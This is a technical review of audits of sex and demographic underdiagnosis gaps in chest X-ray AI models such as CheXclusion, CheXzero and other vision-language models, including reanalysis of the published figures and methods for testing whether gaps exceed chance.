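The 2021 audit gives one underdiagnosis rate for each sex, and a higher rate is worse. Because the team counted uncertain labels as negative, an X-ray in MIMIC-CXR or CheXpert whose report mentions only a possible pneumonia counts as healthy. The table lists the groups with the highest underdiagnosis rate in each setting.

| Training data | Sex | Age group | Age group among women |
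|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Women | 0–20 | 0–20 |
| CheXpert | Women | 20–40 | 20–40 |
| ChestX-ray8 | Men | Over 80 | 0–20 |
| All three pooled | Women | 0–20 | 0–20 |

In all four settings, the sex with the higher underdiagnosis rate had the lower overdiagnosis rate, so the ChestX-ray8 model labelled men healthy more often than women, whether or not they were ill. The pooled result adds less evidence than a fourth dataset would, because most of its test images come from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, where women had the higher underdiagnosis rate.

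The audit charts the rates for women and men without giving the numbers. The earlier version of *CheXclusion* gives some numbers from a first analysis of underdiagnosis in MIMIC-CXR. The team later revised the average sensitivity gap for the models used in that analysis, so these rates may differ from those in the 2021 charts.

| Race or ethnicity, MIMIC-CXR | Underdiagnosis rate, men | Underdiagnosis rate, women |
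|---|---|---|
| White | 0.178 | 0.138 |
| Black | 0.207 | 0.275 |
| Hispanic | 0.117 | 0.459 |
| Asian | 0.169 | 0.269 |
| Native American | 0.190 | 0.135 |
| Other | 0.206 | 0.160 |

The models labeled 46 of every 100 images of sick Hispanic women "No Finding", by far the highest rate, compared with 14 for white women and 12 for Hispanic men. The 2021 audit again found a higher rate in Hispanic women than in white women, its main example of a disadvantage that is larger where two groups overlap.

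The models miss Hispanic women at the highest rate of the 12 groups and Hispanic men at the lowest, so ethnicity alone cannot explain the difference. Hispanic patients account for only about 6% of the images, and race is known only for patients admitted to intensive care, which leaves out about 100,000 X-rays. The difference could come from the age or diseases of the Hispanic women in this sample, since the printed rates do not adjust for either. Critics later argued that flaws in the test data could produce some of the differences the study found.

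White women, however, had a lower underdiagnosis rate than white men, and white patients make up 65% of the images. The earlier version of *CheXclusion* states that women had the higher rate when averaged over all races. That is true if every race counts equally, which gives averages of 0.239 for women and 0.178 for men. Weighting each race by its share of the images gives about 0.189 and 0.180, which removes most of the difference. This weighting is rough because the shares cover both sexes and include healthy patients.

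The same table also breaks the rates down by insurance. Women had higher rates than men among patients with Medicaid, the US program for people with low incomes (0.362 against 0.242), and among those with other insurance (0.225 against 0.153). Among patients with Medicare, which mainly covers people over 65, women had the lower rate (0.153 against 0.171). Weighting these groups by their share of the images gives about 0.204 for women and 0.169 for men. With either weighting, women fared worse than men in MIMIC-CXR, by one to three and a half sick patients in 100.

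The insurance figures also suggest that age matters, because women did worse than men in the groups that include most of the younger patients. The 2021 audit found the highest underdiagnosis in the youngest patients, both in MIMIC-CXR and in the pooled data. If the sick women in a test set are younger on average than the sick men, part of the sex gap is due to age. An auditor can check this by comparing women and men within each age group.

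### Why men did worse in ChestX-ray8

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest several reasons why the result for ChestX-ray8 differs, but they did not test them. One is that the NIH Clinical Center admits patients selectively, which may give it an unusual mix of diseases. In the earlier example with lung lesions and effusions, a different mix in women and men was enough to make their underdiagnosis rates differ. Comparing the diseases of the men and women the classifier missed would show whether that happened here. The team made this comparison by race and sex together, which is possible only in MIMIC-CXR because the other two datasets do not record race.

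Another possible reason is that ChestX-ray8 has only frontal views. The team could have tested this by recalculating the rates for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert on frontal images alone. If men had the higher rate there too, the views would explain the reversal.

The team also points to the labels, since "No Finding" refers to a different list of diseases in ChestX-ray8. The pooled model used shared labels for all the images, so it could have helped test this explanation. Women had the higher underdiagnosis rate in the pooled data, but ChestX-ray8 images make up a tenth of that test set. The rates for men and women on these images alone would show whether men still did worse with the shared labels.

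The team also cites small numbers, noting that the test set has only 37 "No Finding" images of patients over 80. That may explain the odd result for the oldest patients, but not the one for men. If the test set resembles the whole dataset, it contains well over 1,000 images of sick patients of each sex.

The reversal is compatible with the count of 8 out of 14 from *CheXclusion*. That count concerns the scores for the 14 diseases, which can disagree with the separate score for "No Finding". A model can call the same image positive for both pleural effusion and "No Finding", and the audit then counts a missed patient even though the model found the disease. A model can also miss every disease in an image and still not label it "No Finding". The two results also come from different networks.

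The F1 rule makes the underdiagnosis rate harder to interpret for "No Finding". This label is so common in ChestX-ray8 that a model that gave it to every image would have an F1 of 0.70. For calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, so here it is between 0.35 and 0.50. At such a threshold, the model labels some patients "No Finding" even though their scores indicate that they are more likely sick than healthy. A hospital would be unlikely to choose this threshold for triage, and the sex gap in underdiagnosis could be different at the stricter threshold it would choose.

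### What to quote as the ChestX-ray8 finding

*CheXclusion* reports an average absolute sex gap of 0.190 across 14 findings for a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray8, with lower sensitivity in women for 8 of the findings. The 0.190 may be twice the difference in sensitivity. It was measured on one network, with thresholds that maximize F1 and a test set of 6,373 images, so it is not a property of the dataset or of chest X-ray models in general.

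The 0.190 figure is an average of gaps in both directions, so it does not mean that the model misses 19% more women than men. The text does not identify which sex did worse on the enlarged heart finding, so it does not support a claim that the model misses it 39 points more often in women. ChestX-ray8 is also not an example of the underdiagnosis of women, because the 2021 audit found the higher rate in men.

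A writer who needs a result about women in this dataset can use the three gaps that *CheXclusion* reports with a sign, those for consolidation, nodule and pneumothorax. These gaps follow the definition in the methods section, so the doubt about doubling does not affect them. *CheXclusion* highlights these findings because women make up 45% of the patients with each, to support its argument that a group's share of the patients does not reliably predict its gap. The three are not a representative sample of the 14 findings, and a writer who quotes only the consolidation gap should mention that the pneumothorax gap has the opposite sign.

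## Comparing the size of the gap in later audits

Most sex gaps reported since 2021 are smaller than the 0.190 in *CheXclusion*. Gaps averaged over many findings range from 0.01 to 0.07, and gaps for single findings reach 0.13 and 0.24. Models usually miss disease more often in women, but several audits found no clear difference, and on ChestX-ray8 the direction of the gap depended on the model.

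In three of the audits, the researchers trained the classifiers they tested. *Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) covers pneumonia, *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) covers COVID-19, and *Intersection of Performance, Interpretability, and Fairness in Neural Prototype Tree* (Chen, Alfred and colleagues, 2024) covers the findings in all three large public datasets.

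Four more audits tested foundation models, which are pretrained on very many images so that others can adapt them to particular tasks. *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker and colleagues, 2023) and *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) trained small classifiers on these models' output. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang and colleagues, 2025) and *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested vision-language models, which process images and text together and can look for any finding the user names.

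| Audit | Model | Test data | Threshold rule | Sex gap (95% interval) | Sex missed more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haupt and colleagues | InceptionV3 | 1,000 images, pneumonia | One value from validation images | −0.020 (−0.090 to +0.049) | Women, by 5 cases in 250 |
| Chen and colleagues | Prototype tree, smallest to largest | ChestX-ray8, 14 findings | Not stated | Average absolute gap 0.054, falling to 0.013 (no interval) | Women for all 14, then men for 8 |
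| Chen and colleagues | Same | CheXpert, 13 findings | Not stated | 0.062, falling to 0.012 (no interval) | Women for all 13 at both sizes |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | MIMIC-CXR, 13 findings | Not stated | 0.066, falling to 0.014 (no interval) | Women for all 13, then for 9 |
| Harkness and colleagues | Vision transformer on cropped images | 11,204 images from Leeds, COVID-19 | Score of 0.5 | −0.13 (no interval) | Women |
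| Glocker and colleagues | Classifiers on a frozen foundation model | 38,240 CheXpert images | False positive rate of 0.20 overall | Youden index for "No Finding" 6.8% to 7.8% below average in women | Unclear from this measure |
| Askari and Golnari | Classifiers on two frozen encoders | ChestX-ray8, 3,000 patients | Highest Youden index | Underdiagnosis rate 0.008 to 0.041 higher in women | Women |
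| Askari and Golnari | Classifiers on three frozen encoders | CheXpert, 3,000 patients | Highest Youden index | Underdiagnosis gap near zero | Neither |
| Yang and colleagues | CheXzero | 39,053 PadChest images, 48 findings | Highest Youden index | Largest absolute gap 0.241 (0.225 to 0.260) | Not stated for each finding |
| Kale and Bajwa | Five vision-language models | 6,048 questions on ChestX-ray8 | Yes-or-no answer | None significant; smallest detectable gap 0.051 | Neither |

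### Pneumonia: similar sensitivity, more false alarms in women

Haupt and colleagues trained InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on a pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America. They set aside 1,000 test images, 250 with pneumonia and 250 without for each sex. They trained the network five times with different random seeds, averaged the five scores for each image, and applied the same threshold, 0.462, to both sexes.

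The model found 205 of the 250 cases in men and 200 of the 250 in women. The gap, female minus male, is −0.020, with an interval from −0.090 to +0.049. (The paper subtracts the other way and reports +0.020, from −0.049 to +0.090.) Unlike the intervals in *CheXclusion*, this one includes the error from testing a limited number of patients. The data are compatible with the model missing up to 9 more per 100 cases in women than in men, or up to 5 more per 100 in men than in women, so the result does not establish that sensitivity is equal.

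The model did worse for women on other measures. It raised a false alarm for 73 of the 250 women without pneumonia and 55 of the 250 men without it, a difference of 0.073 (0.006 to 0.145). The AUROC was 0.837 in women and 0.882 in men, a difference of 0.045 (0.002 to 0.091). Both intervals only just exclude zero, but the pattern matches the earlier example in which healthy women score higher than healthy men. Of the model's positive calls, 73% were correct in women and 79% in men, on a test set where half of each sex had pneumonia.

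### A smaller gap with a more complex model

Chen and colleagues measured how the gap changes with model complexity. In their neural prototype tree, a convolutional network turns the X-ray into a map of features, and a decision tree compares parts of that map with typical image patches learned in training. At each branching point, the image takes one branch if it contains a close match and the other if it does not, until it reaches an end point that gives a probability of disease. A radiologist can follow this path, but a tree with few branching points can make only crude distinctions. The team trained a separate model for each finding and varied the number of branching points from 1 to 31. The results for ChestX-ray8 were as follows.

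| Branching points | Average AUROC | Average absolute sex gap | Findings with lower sensitivity in women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.779 | 0.054 | 14 of 14 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.036 | 14 of 14 |
| 7 | 0.833 | 0.022 | 8 of 14 |
| 15 | 0.848 | 0.018 | 11 of 14 |
| 31 | 0.853 | 0.013 | 6 of 14 |

The gap fell by three quarters as the AUROC rose, and the largest tree was less sensitive for men than for women on most findings. Chen and colleagues suggest that small trees cannot capture the details that matter for smaller groups of patients. AUROC does not fully explain the gaps, because an ordinary ResNet-152 had larger gaps, averaged over sex and the other patient attributes, than trees with a similar AUROC.

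These gaps are also much smaller than the 0.190 that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported for the same dataset. Halving their figure, in case their definition doubled it, still leaves 0.095, nearly twice the largest gap in the table. The two teams used different networks and different test images.

The smallest value, 0.013, seems too small for a test set of this size. At a sensitivity of 0.80, chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.013 if every finding had about 1,200 test images of each sex, or some 34,000 positive labels for 14 findings. The test set was 20% of the data, about 22,400 images, of which roughly 10,300 show any finding at all. Those images would have to show more than three findings each, on average. The gap could still be this small if the team averaged its five training runs before taking absolute values, or if the thresholds put sensitivity close to 0 or 1.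 The article's main tables give neither the sensitivities nor the thresholds, so the downward trend is more informative than the final value.

### COVID-19: a gap that may follow severity

Harkness and colleagues trained ten published network designs on X-rays from 25 UK hospitals and tested them on images from Leeds. The models missed a greater share of COVID-19 cases in women than in men. For example, a vision transformer trained on images cropped to the lungs detected 75% of the cases in men and 62% in women. The AUROC differed significantly between the sexes for 5 of the 10 models.

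The Leeds data contained 1,061 images of men with COVID-19 and 691 of women. If the images are treated as independent, the sampling interval for the gap of −0.13 is roughly −0.17 to −0.09, so the limited number of patients is unlikely to explain it. At these rates the model missed COVID-19 in about 260 images of each sex, although the test set had a third fewer images of infected women. But the gap comes from one of 13 trained models, not an average across them, and Harkness and colleagues cite it because it shows the difference clearly.

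In this audit, an X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive PCR test between 14 days before and 28 days after the X-ray. Some infected people never develop pneumonia, and their X-rays show nothing for a model to find. If that happens more often in women, even a model that reads every image correctly will have lower sensitivity in women.

Harkness and colleagues suggest that disease severity may explain the gap, since the models did better in groups that tend to have more severe COVID-19, including men. They could test the effect of severity, but not of sex, on a Spanish dataset in which radiologists had graded the images. Their best model missed 94% of mild cases, about 70% of moderate ones and 33% of severe ones. At these rates, sensitivity would be 0.06 lower in a group with 10 more mild cases and 10 fewer severe cases per 100 patients. Differences in severity could therefore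 produce much of the gap, but a direct test would compare women and men with the same grade.

Most models still did worse in women after the researchers removed patients with other types of pneumonia, so different rates of those diseases in the two sexes do not account for the gap. Cropping the images to the lungs did not remove the gap either.

### Classifiers built on foundation models

Glocker and colleagues examined a foundation model pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. Outside researchers could send it an image and receive a list of features but could not retrain it. The team trained three small classifiers on the features of 76,205 CheXpert images and compared them with a DenseNet-121 trained on the same images. They resampled the test images so that the groups matched in age and in how common each disease was.

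For the "No Finding" label, the Youden index of the three classifiers was 6.8% to 7.8% lower in women than the average over all groups. These are relative differences, so if the average index were 0.50, women's would be 0.034 to 0.039 lower. For this label, the index is the share of healthy patients whom the model clears minus the share of sick patients whom it clears. A lower value in women can mean that the model clears more sick women or fewer healthy ones. Only the first is underdiagnosis, so the result does not show which sex's disease the model misses more often. The DenseNet performed better overall and had smaller differences between groups, which is a reason not to assume that a model with more pretraining will be fairer.

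Askari and Golnari measured underdiagnosis in small classifiers trained on the features of frozen encoders, including the radiology-specific RAD-DINO. On ChestX-ray8, the classifiers labelled sick women "No Finding" more often than sick men, by 0.8 to 4.1 percentage points depending on the setup, whereas the 2021 audit by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the higher rate in men. On CheXpert, Askari and Golnari found almost no sex gap, whereas the 2021 audit found a higher rate in women.

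The choice of threshold may explain part of the reversal. The 2021 audit maximized F1, which puts the threshold between 0.35 and 0.50 for calibrated "No Finding" scores on ChestX-ray8. Askari and Golnari maximized the Youden index, which for calibrated scores puts the threshold at the label's prevalence, about 0.54. Their models therefore cleared patients only at a higher score. The networks and test patients also differed, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the threshold. RAD-DINO's developers had used CheXpert images in pretraining, so its results on that dataset may be better than they would be on new patients.

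Age gaps are larger than sex gaps in most of these audits. Chen and colleagues, using the smallest tree on ChestX-ray8, found an average gap of 0.112 between age groups and 0.054 between the sexes. *Demographic Bias in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, by Chavoshi, Li and colleagues, compares three foundation models on 1.3 million X-rays and reports that error rates for normal and abnormal images differ by up to 0.298 between age groups. It shows the smaller sex differences only in a figure.

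Differences in underdiagnosis between age groups can account for part of a sex gap if the women and men differ in age. In one of Askari and Golnari's CheXpert models, the underdiagnosis rate was 0.167 higher in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. Suppose that, among every 100 sick patients of each sex, 10 more women than men were under 40 and 10 fewer were in the largest age group. The underdiagnosis rate would be 0.017 higher in women even if sex itself made no difference. That would be substantial compared with a sex gap between 0.008 and 0.041.

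### Vision-language models

CheXzero, the main model in the audit by Yang and colleagues, learned from MIMIC-CXR images and the reports written about them, without any disease labels. To detect pneumonia, it measures how well an X-ray matches each of two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia". This lets an auditor test the model on findings it wasn't trained to detect.

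Yang and colleagues compared a model's sensitivity in male and female patients on PadChest, a Spanish dataset with 174 findings. They kept the 48 findings that had more than 100 images and an AUROC of at least 0.7. Sensitivity differed between the sexes by more than 0.05 for 31 of these findings, and the largest gap was 0.241, for multiple nodules.

The published interval for that gap, 0.225 to 0.260, is far too narrow, because the dataset had only 102 images with multiple nodules. If half were of women, the interval would extend at least 0.11 on either side of the gap, and no other split would bring it close to the published width. Chance has also probably exaggerated this gap, since it is the largest of 48. For a finding with 50 images of each sex and a sensitivity of 0.70, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.05 more than half the time. Many of the 48 findings may have had more images,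 but the count of 31 does not by itself show a widespread difference.

Kale and Bajwa asked five openly available models yes-or-no questions about seven findings in ChestX-ray8. To avoid differences in age and disease between the sexes, they used the same number of images for every combination of sex, age band, finding and correct answer. After correcting for multiple tests, they found no difference between women and men. The smallest gap they could reliably detect was 0.051, which matches a comparison of all seven findings together, with 1,512 positive images for each sex. A single finding had only 216 positive images per sex, so by the same formula its gap would have to reach about 0.13 to be reliably detected.

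In this audit, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL had no sex gap for pneumothorax because they detected none of the 432 cases, and this equality has no value for patients. HuatuoGPT-Vision also found only 3 effusions, 3 masses and 1 nodule among 432 images of each. MedGemma found 38% of the pneumothoraces and Lingshu 67%, so comparing the sexes is somewhat informative for these two models.

Changing the wording of the question affects these models much like changing a decision threshold. HuatuoGPT-Vision detected 0.2% of nodules when Kale and Bajwa asked for an answer with a short explanation, and 79% when they asked for a single word. False alarms rose by about as much, so the model had become more likely to answer "yes" but no better at recognizing nodules. A sex gap measured with one wording may therefore not hold for another.

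A model can also reach equal sensitivity by ignoring the X-ray. In a separate audit of eight systems, *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) found that LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, which gives it a sensitivity of 100% in both women and men. When each X-ray was replaced with one from another patient for whom the correct answer was the opposite, LLaVA-Med changed none of its correct answers, while the four systems that used the image changed 48% to 60% of theirs. Auditors can run this check on a vision-language model before measuring a sex gap.

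### Whether radiologists show a gap too

Yang and colleagues compared CheXzero with three board-certified radiologists on the same 666 CheXpert images. CheXzero was about as accurate as the radiologists or better, but it had a larger difference in missed cases between women and men for all three findings the article highlights: pleural effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the heart and the central part of the chest). The article shows the sizes of these gaps only in charts.

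The text instead gives a P value of about 10⁻¹³¹ for the sex comparison on enlarged cardiomediastinum. A value that small probably comes from treating the 1,000 bootstrap samples, random redraws of the same test images, as separate observations. Drawing more samples can make such a P value as small as desired. Even if all 666 images had shown the finding, the sex gap would have had a margin of error of about 0.06 at a sensitivity near 0.80.

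Two features of the design also favor the radiologists. Yang and colleagues averaged the assessments of three readers, which removes some of the chance variation that remains in a single model's results. Radiologists also set the correct answers by looking at the X-rays, so a disease that is hard for any radiologist to see in women would not count as a miss. The model's threshold came from the Youden rule, while each radiologist decided when to call a finding present. Since the size of a gap changes with overall sensitivity, a fairer comparison would set the model's threshold to match the radiologists' sensitivity across all patients.

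The model's accuracy relative to radiologists also varies between tests. In the audit by Lotfinia and colleagues, two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases answered 86% and 82% correctly, while the systems answered 50% to 73% correctly.

*Radiological Findings of Chest X-Rays During the Hajj Seasons* (Alsaleh, Almosabahi and colleagues, 2025) examined human readers without any model. Radiologists reinterpreted X-rays of pilgrims to Mecca without seeing the earlier readings or the patients' histories. The readings differed for 109 of 1,877 usable images. Based on the published percentages, they differed for about 7.3% of the images of women and 4.7% of those of men, an odds ratio of 1.59 (1.08 to 2.34).

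When Alsaleh and colleagues adjusted for age and for whether the X-ray was abnormal, the odds ratio for women rose to 2.97 (1.45 to 6.07). The same analysis gives abnormal X-rays more than ten times the odds of disagreement, although the raw rates for normal and abnormal images were almost identical (6.2% and 5.6%). The team does not explain this conflict, so the unadjusted figure is safer to quote.

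When two readings differed, one reader may have missed a finding or the other may have reported one that was not there, and the study could not determine who was right. The disagreement suggests that women's X-rays are harder to read consistently, at least in these clinics, but it does not show that radiologists miss disease more often in women. Showing that would require measuring each reader's sensitivity for women and for men against a reference that does not depend on reading the X-ray, such as a CT scan or a later confirmed diagnosis.

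### Why the rows cannot be averaged

Only two rows of the table give a signed gap in sensitivity for a disease, −0.020 for pneumonia and −0.13 for COVID-19. The usual method of combining studies, which gives more weight to the more precise ones, yields a gap of about −0.10 if we use the margin of error estimated above for the COVID-19 result. This combined gap lies outside the interval for the pneumonia model and describes neither disease. Chance would not readily explain the difference between the two gaps, which is a reason to investigate how the studies differ instead of averaging them.

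The other rows give absolute gaps, underdiagnosis rates or a Youden index for "No Finding", and these measures cannot be converted into one another without the underlying counts.

Several rows also reuse the same patients. ChestX-ray8 supplied the test images for Chen and colleagues, Askari and Golnari, and Kale and Bajwa, and CheXpert appears in four of the seven audits. Agreement between audits of the same dataset is weak evidence about patients elsewhere, and averaging the audits would count that dataset's peculiarities several times. Yang and colleagues found that the dataset can even change which model has the smaller gap. CheXzero had smaller gaps than a conventional DenseNet on MIMIC-CXR, the source of its training images, but the DenseNet generally had smaller gaps on the other four datasets.

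The studies also selected their results differently. The 0.241 from PadChest is the largest of 48 gaps, and the −0.13 from Leeds is an example chosen from 13 models, while the averages by Chen and colleagues include every finding. Averaging the rows would mix extreme cases with typical ones. Most rows lack a usable interval, so there is no sound way to weight them.

Audits would be comparable if each reported, for every finding and each sex, how many images had the finding, how many did not, and how many of each group the model classified as positive. Anyone could then calculate the same gap for every audit and combine audits of the same disease at similar thresholds. The pneumonia audit comes closest, because its counts are complete. A hospital choosing a commercial product needs these counts at the product's own threshold. The models in the table are research models or openly available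 ones, and their gaps do not predict the gap in a commercial product.

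## Testing whether a gap is larger than chance and where it arises

An audit measures sensitivity on a limited number of patients, so the values for the two sexes will rarely be identical, even if the model detects disease equally well in both. An auditor first needs to check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain. If it is, the gap can come from the ranking, when the model separates sick from healthy patients less well in one sex, or from the threshold, when the model separates them equally well but gives one sex lower scores overall.

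### How large a gap chance produces

Suppose that the true sensitivity is p in both sexes and that the test set has n positive images of each. The measured sensitivity in one sex then has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The gap is the difference between two such measurements, so its standard error is larger by a factor of √2:

SE(gap) = √(2p(1 − p)/n).

Chance gaps follow roughly a normal distribution around zero. The average size of such a gap, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard error. For p = 0.5 this simplifies to

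average absolute gap from chance = 1/√(πn).

With 11 positive images per sex, the chance gap is 1/√34.6 = 0.170. It falls to 0.080 with 50 images and 0.048 with 140. Halving it takes four times as many images. These figures assume a sensitivity of 0.5, which gives the largest chance gap. At a sensitivity of 0.8 or 0.2, the gap is a fifth smaller.

Wang and colleagues list how many images in ChestX-ray8 have each finding, from 227 for hernia to 19,871 for infiltration, but do not split the counts by sex. If a test set had a tenth of the images and equal numbers of women and men, about 11 images per sex would show a hernia and 139 an enlarged heart. The *CheXclusion* test set had 6,373 images, 5.7% of the dataset, so the same calculation gives about 6 images per sex with a hernia and 79 with an enlarged heart.

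An even split between the sexes is a reasonable assumption. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) gives counts for ChestX-ray8 that add up to 2,585 pneumothorax images of women and 2,717 of men. For hernia and cardiomegaly, the training data in *MedImageInsight for Thoracic Cavity Health Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) are a rough guide, since they mix ChestX-ray8 with images from Indian and UK hospitals. They include 75 hernia images of women and 54 of men, and 860 cardiomegaly images of women and 766 of men. Even a split as uneven as the one for hernia raises the gap expected by chance by only about 1% compared with an even split.

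The table shows the results of applying the formula to all 14 findings, with a sensitivity of 0.5. The last column lists the gaps that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report numerically. Cardiomegaly has two values because the published number may be twice the difference in sensitivity.

| Finding | Images in ChestX-ray8 | Positive test images per sex (estimate) | Average gap from chance | Gap that chance exceeds 1 time in 20 | Published gap |
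|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 19,871 | 565 | 0.024 | 0.06 | |
| Effusion | 13,307 | 378 | 0.029 | 0.07 | |
| Atelectasis | 11,535 | 328 | 0.031 | 0.08 | |
| Nodule | 6,323 | 180 | 0.042 | 0.10 | −0.079 |
| Mass | 5,746 | 163 | 0.044 | 0.11 | 0.001 |
| Pneumothorax | 5,298 | 151 | 0.046 | 0.11 | +0.047 |
| Consolidation | 4,667 | 133 | 0.049 | 0.12 | −0.155 |
| Pleural thickening | 3,385 | 96 | 0.058 | 0.14 | |
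| Cardiomegaly | 2,772 | 79 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 0.393 or 0.197 |
| Emphysema | 2,516 | 72 | 0.067 | 0.16 | |
| Edema | 2,303 | 65 | 0.070 | 0.17 | |
| Fibrosis | 1,686 | 48 | 0.082 | 0.20 | |
| Pneumonia | 1,353 | 38 | 0.091 | 0.22 | |
| Hernia | 227 | 6 | 0.222 | 0.55 | |

For hernia, detecting one more positive image in one sex raises that sex's sensitivity by about 0.17, so a gap of 0.2 or 0.3 would be weak evidence of a real difference. The cardiomegaly gap is much larger than chance would normally produce, whichever of its two values is right. Of the three gaps with a known sign, only the one for consolidation exceeds its limit. Chance alone would give an average absolute gap of about 0.066 across the 14 findings.

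The confidence intervals in *CheXclusion* reflect only retraining, so they leave out sampling error from the test set. For cardiomegaly, for example, the paper reports an AUROC of 0.915 ± 0.002. The usual formula for the sampling error of an AUROC, by Hanley and McNeil, gives about ± 0.030 for a test set with 158 positive images. The interval over seeds is therefore about 15 times too narrow to describe the uncertainty for new patients.

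The same formula gives the number of images an audit needs. Detecting a true gap of 0.05 four times out of five, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, takes about 1,570 positive images per sex at a sensitivity of 0.5, or 1,000 at 0.8. ChestX-ray8 has about 1,390 cardiomegaly images per sex, so an audit of that finding would have to test nearly the whole dataset, for example by training several models and testing each on the images left out of its training.

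### Repeated images of one patient

These calculations treat every image as a separate patient, but some patients in the public datasets have many images. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) reports between 1 and 184 images per patient in ChestX-ray8 and between 1 and 89 in CheXpert. Two X-rays of the same person usually look alike, so a model that misses an enlarged heart in one will probably miss it in the other. If one woman contributes 20 of the 80 cardiomegaly images of women in a test set, the model's results on her images alone can change the sensitivity in women by up to 0.25.

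To allow for this, an auditor can use a bootstrap that resamples patients instead of images. The auditor draws patients at random from the test set, putting each one back after the draw, until the sample has as many patients as the test set. Each time a patient is drawn, all of their images are added to the sample. The auditor then calculates the sex gap in this sample and repeats the procedure, typically 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap.

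To measure how much the choice matters, Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded race among the patients in their chest X-ray test data, so that the groups differed only by chance, and counted how often a test still gave a p-value below 0.05. A correct test should do so about 5% of the time.

| Measure | Share of false alarms, counting images | Share of false alarms, resampling patients |
|---|---|---|
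| AUROC | 13.3% | 6.2% |
| Sensitivity | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| False positive rate | 52.0% | 5.2% |

A test of the false positive rate that counts images was therefore wrong about half the time. For real groups, including women and men, the difference expected by chance was typically larger when the team resampled patients instead of images, by a factor of 1.44 for sensitivity and 2.10 for the false positive rate. For sensitivity, this is equivalent to having about half as many independent images.

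The factor of 1.44 is a median over many models and over race, sex, age and insurance, so it gives only a rough correction for one dataset. Applying it to the ChestX-ray8 table raises the limit for consolidation from 0.12 to 0.17, above the published gap of 0.155, and the limit for cardiomegaly to about 0.22. A cardiomegaly gap of 0.393 is still clearly above the limit, but a gap of 0.197 is below it.

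The average gap expected from chance rises from 0.066 to roughly 0.09. If the published average of 0.190 is a plain difference, it is about twice what chance would produce, and at least some of the gaps must be real. If the team doubled the differences, the average difference is really 0.095, which is close to what chance would produce, and the published average alone is not evidence of a sex gap in ChestX-ray8.

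Another solution is to keep one image per patient, as Weng and colleagues did. The simple formula then applies, but doing so discards nearly three quarters of the images in an audit of ChestX-ray8. The auditor also has to choose which image to keep for each patient, which affects how many of the remaining images show disease.

A larger test set reduces chance gaps by less if it has many images per patient. The test set that the NIH released with ChestX-ray8 has 25,596 images, four times as many as the one in *CheXclusion*. Pedersen and colleagues count 1,231 pneumothorax images of women in it and 1,434 of men. If the images were independent, the average chance gap for that finding would fall from 0.046 to 0.016. The real reduction is smaller because the test set's images come from only 2,797 patients, about nine images each.

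### Testing many findings at once

If an auditor tests 14 independent findings at the 5% level and the model has no true sex gap, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95¹⁴ = 0.51. An auditor who reports only the largest gap will often report noise.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 14 findings each needs a p-value below 0.05/14 = 0.0036. This keeps the risk of any false alarm at or below 5%, whether or not the findings are independent. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues used it for 33 tests of whether a group's gaps correlate with its share of the patients, but not for the sex gaps themselves.

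The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 × 1/14, the next with 0.05 × 2/14, and so on. The largest p-value below its limit and all smaller ones count as significant. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.010 and 0.030, and the other ten are above 0.05. Only the smallest is significant under Bonferroni. Three are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because 0.010 is below 0.05 × 3/14 = 0.0107, while 0.030 is above 0.05 × 4/14 = 0.0143.

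Both corrections ignore that the gaps for findings that share X-rays vary together. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that accounts for this. In each resample, the method divides every estimate by its standard error and keeps only the largest result, then compares the real estimates with the distribution of these maxima. For 14 unrelated findings, the threshold would be about 2.9 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, and it is lower for overlapping findings.

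By this standard, a cardiomegaly gap of 0.393 is still significant. It is about 3.4 standard errors from zero after the correction for repeated images, compared with 1.7 for consolidation.

### Ranking and threshold in 117 models

Lotfinia and colleagues combined all three safeguards to determine whether differences between groups arise in the ranking or at the threshold. They tested nine of their encoders on chest X-rays, three trained on medical images and six on general images. They fitted a separate classifier for each of 13 findings with each encoder, giving 117 models.

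The team trained each classifier on up to 100,000 images pooled from several hospitals. Each classifier used one threshold for both sexes and all hospitals, set to give a sensitivity of 0.80 on the validation images. Unlike Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, the team left out images with an uncertain label for the finding in question.

For each model, the team tested the absolute sex difference in AUROC, sensitivity or false positive rate. They resampled patients 1,000 times, recalculated the signed difference each time, and subtracted the signed difference found in the full test set. The resulting values show how much the difference varies through sampling alone. The p-value is the share of resamples in which the absolute value is at least as large as the observed absolute difference. The team then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction over all models.

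The table shows how many models had a significant difference between women and men. The number of models varies because ChestX-ray8 and PadChest have usable labels for only 6 of the 13 findings, and VinDr-CXR for 10.

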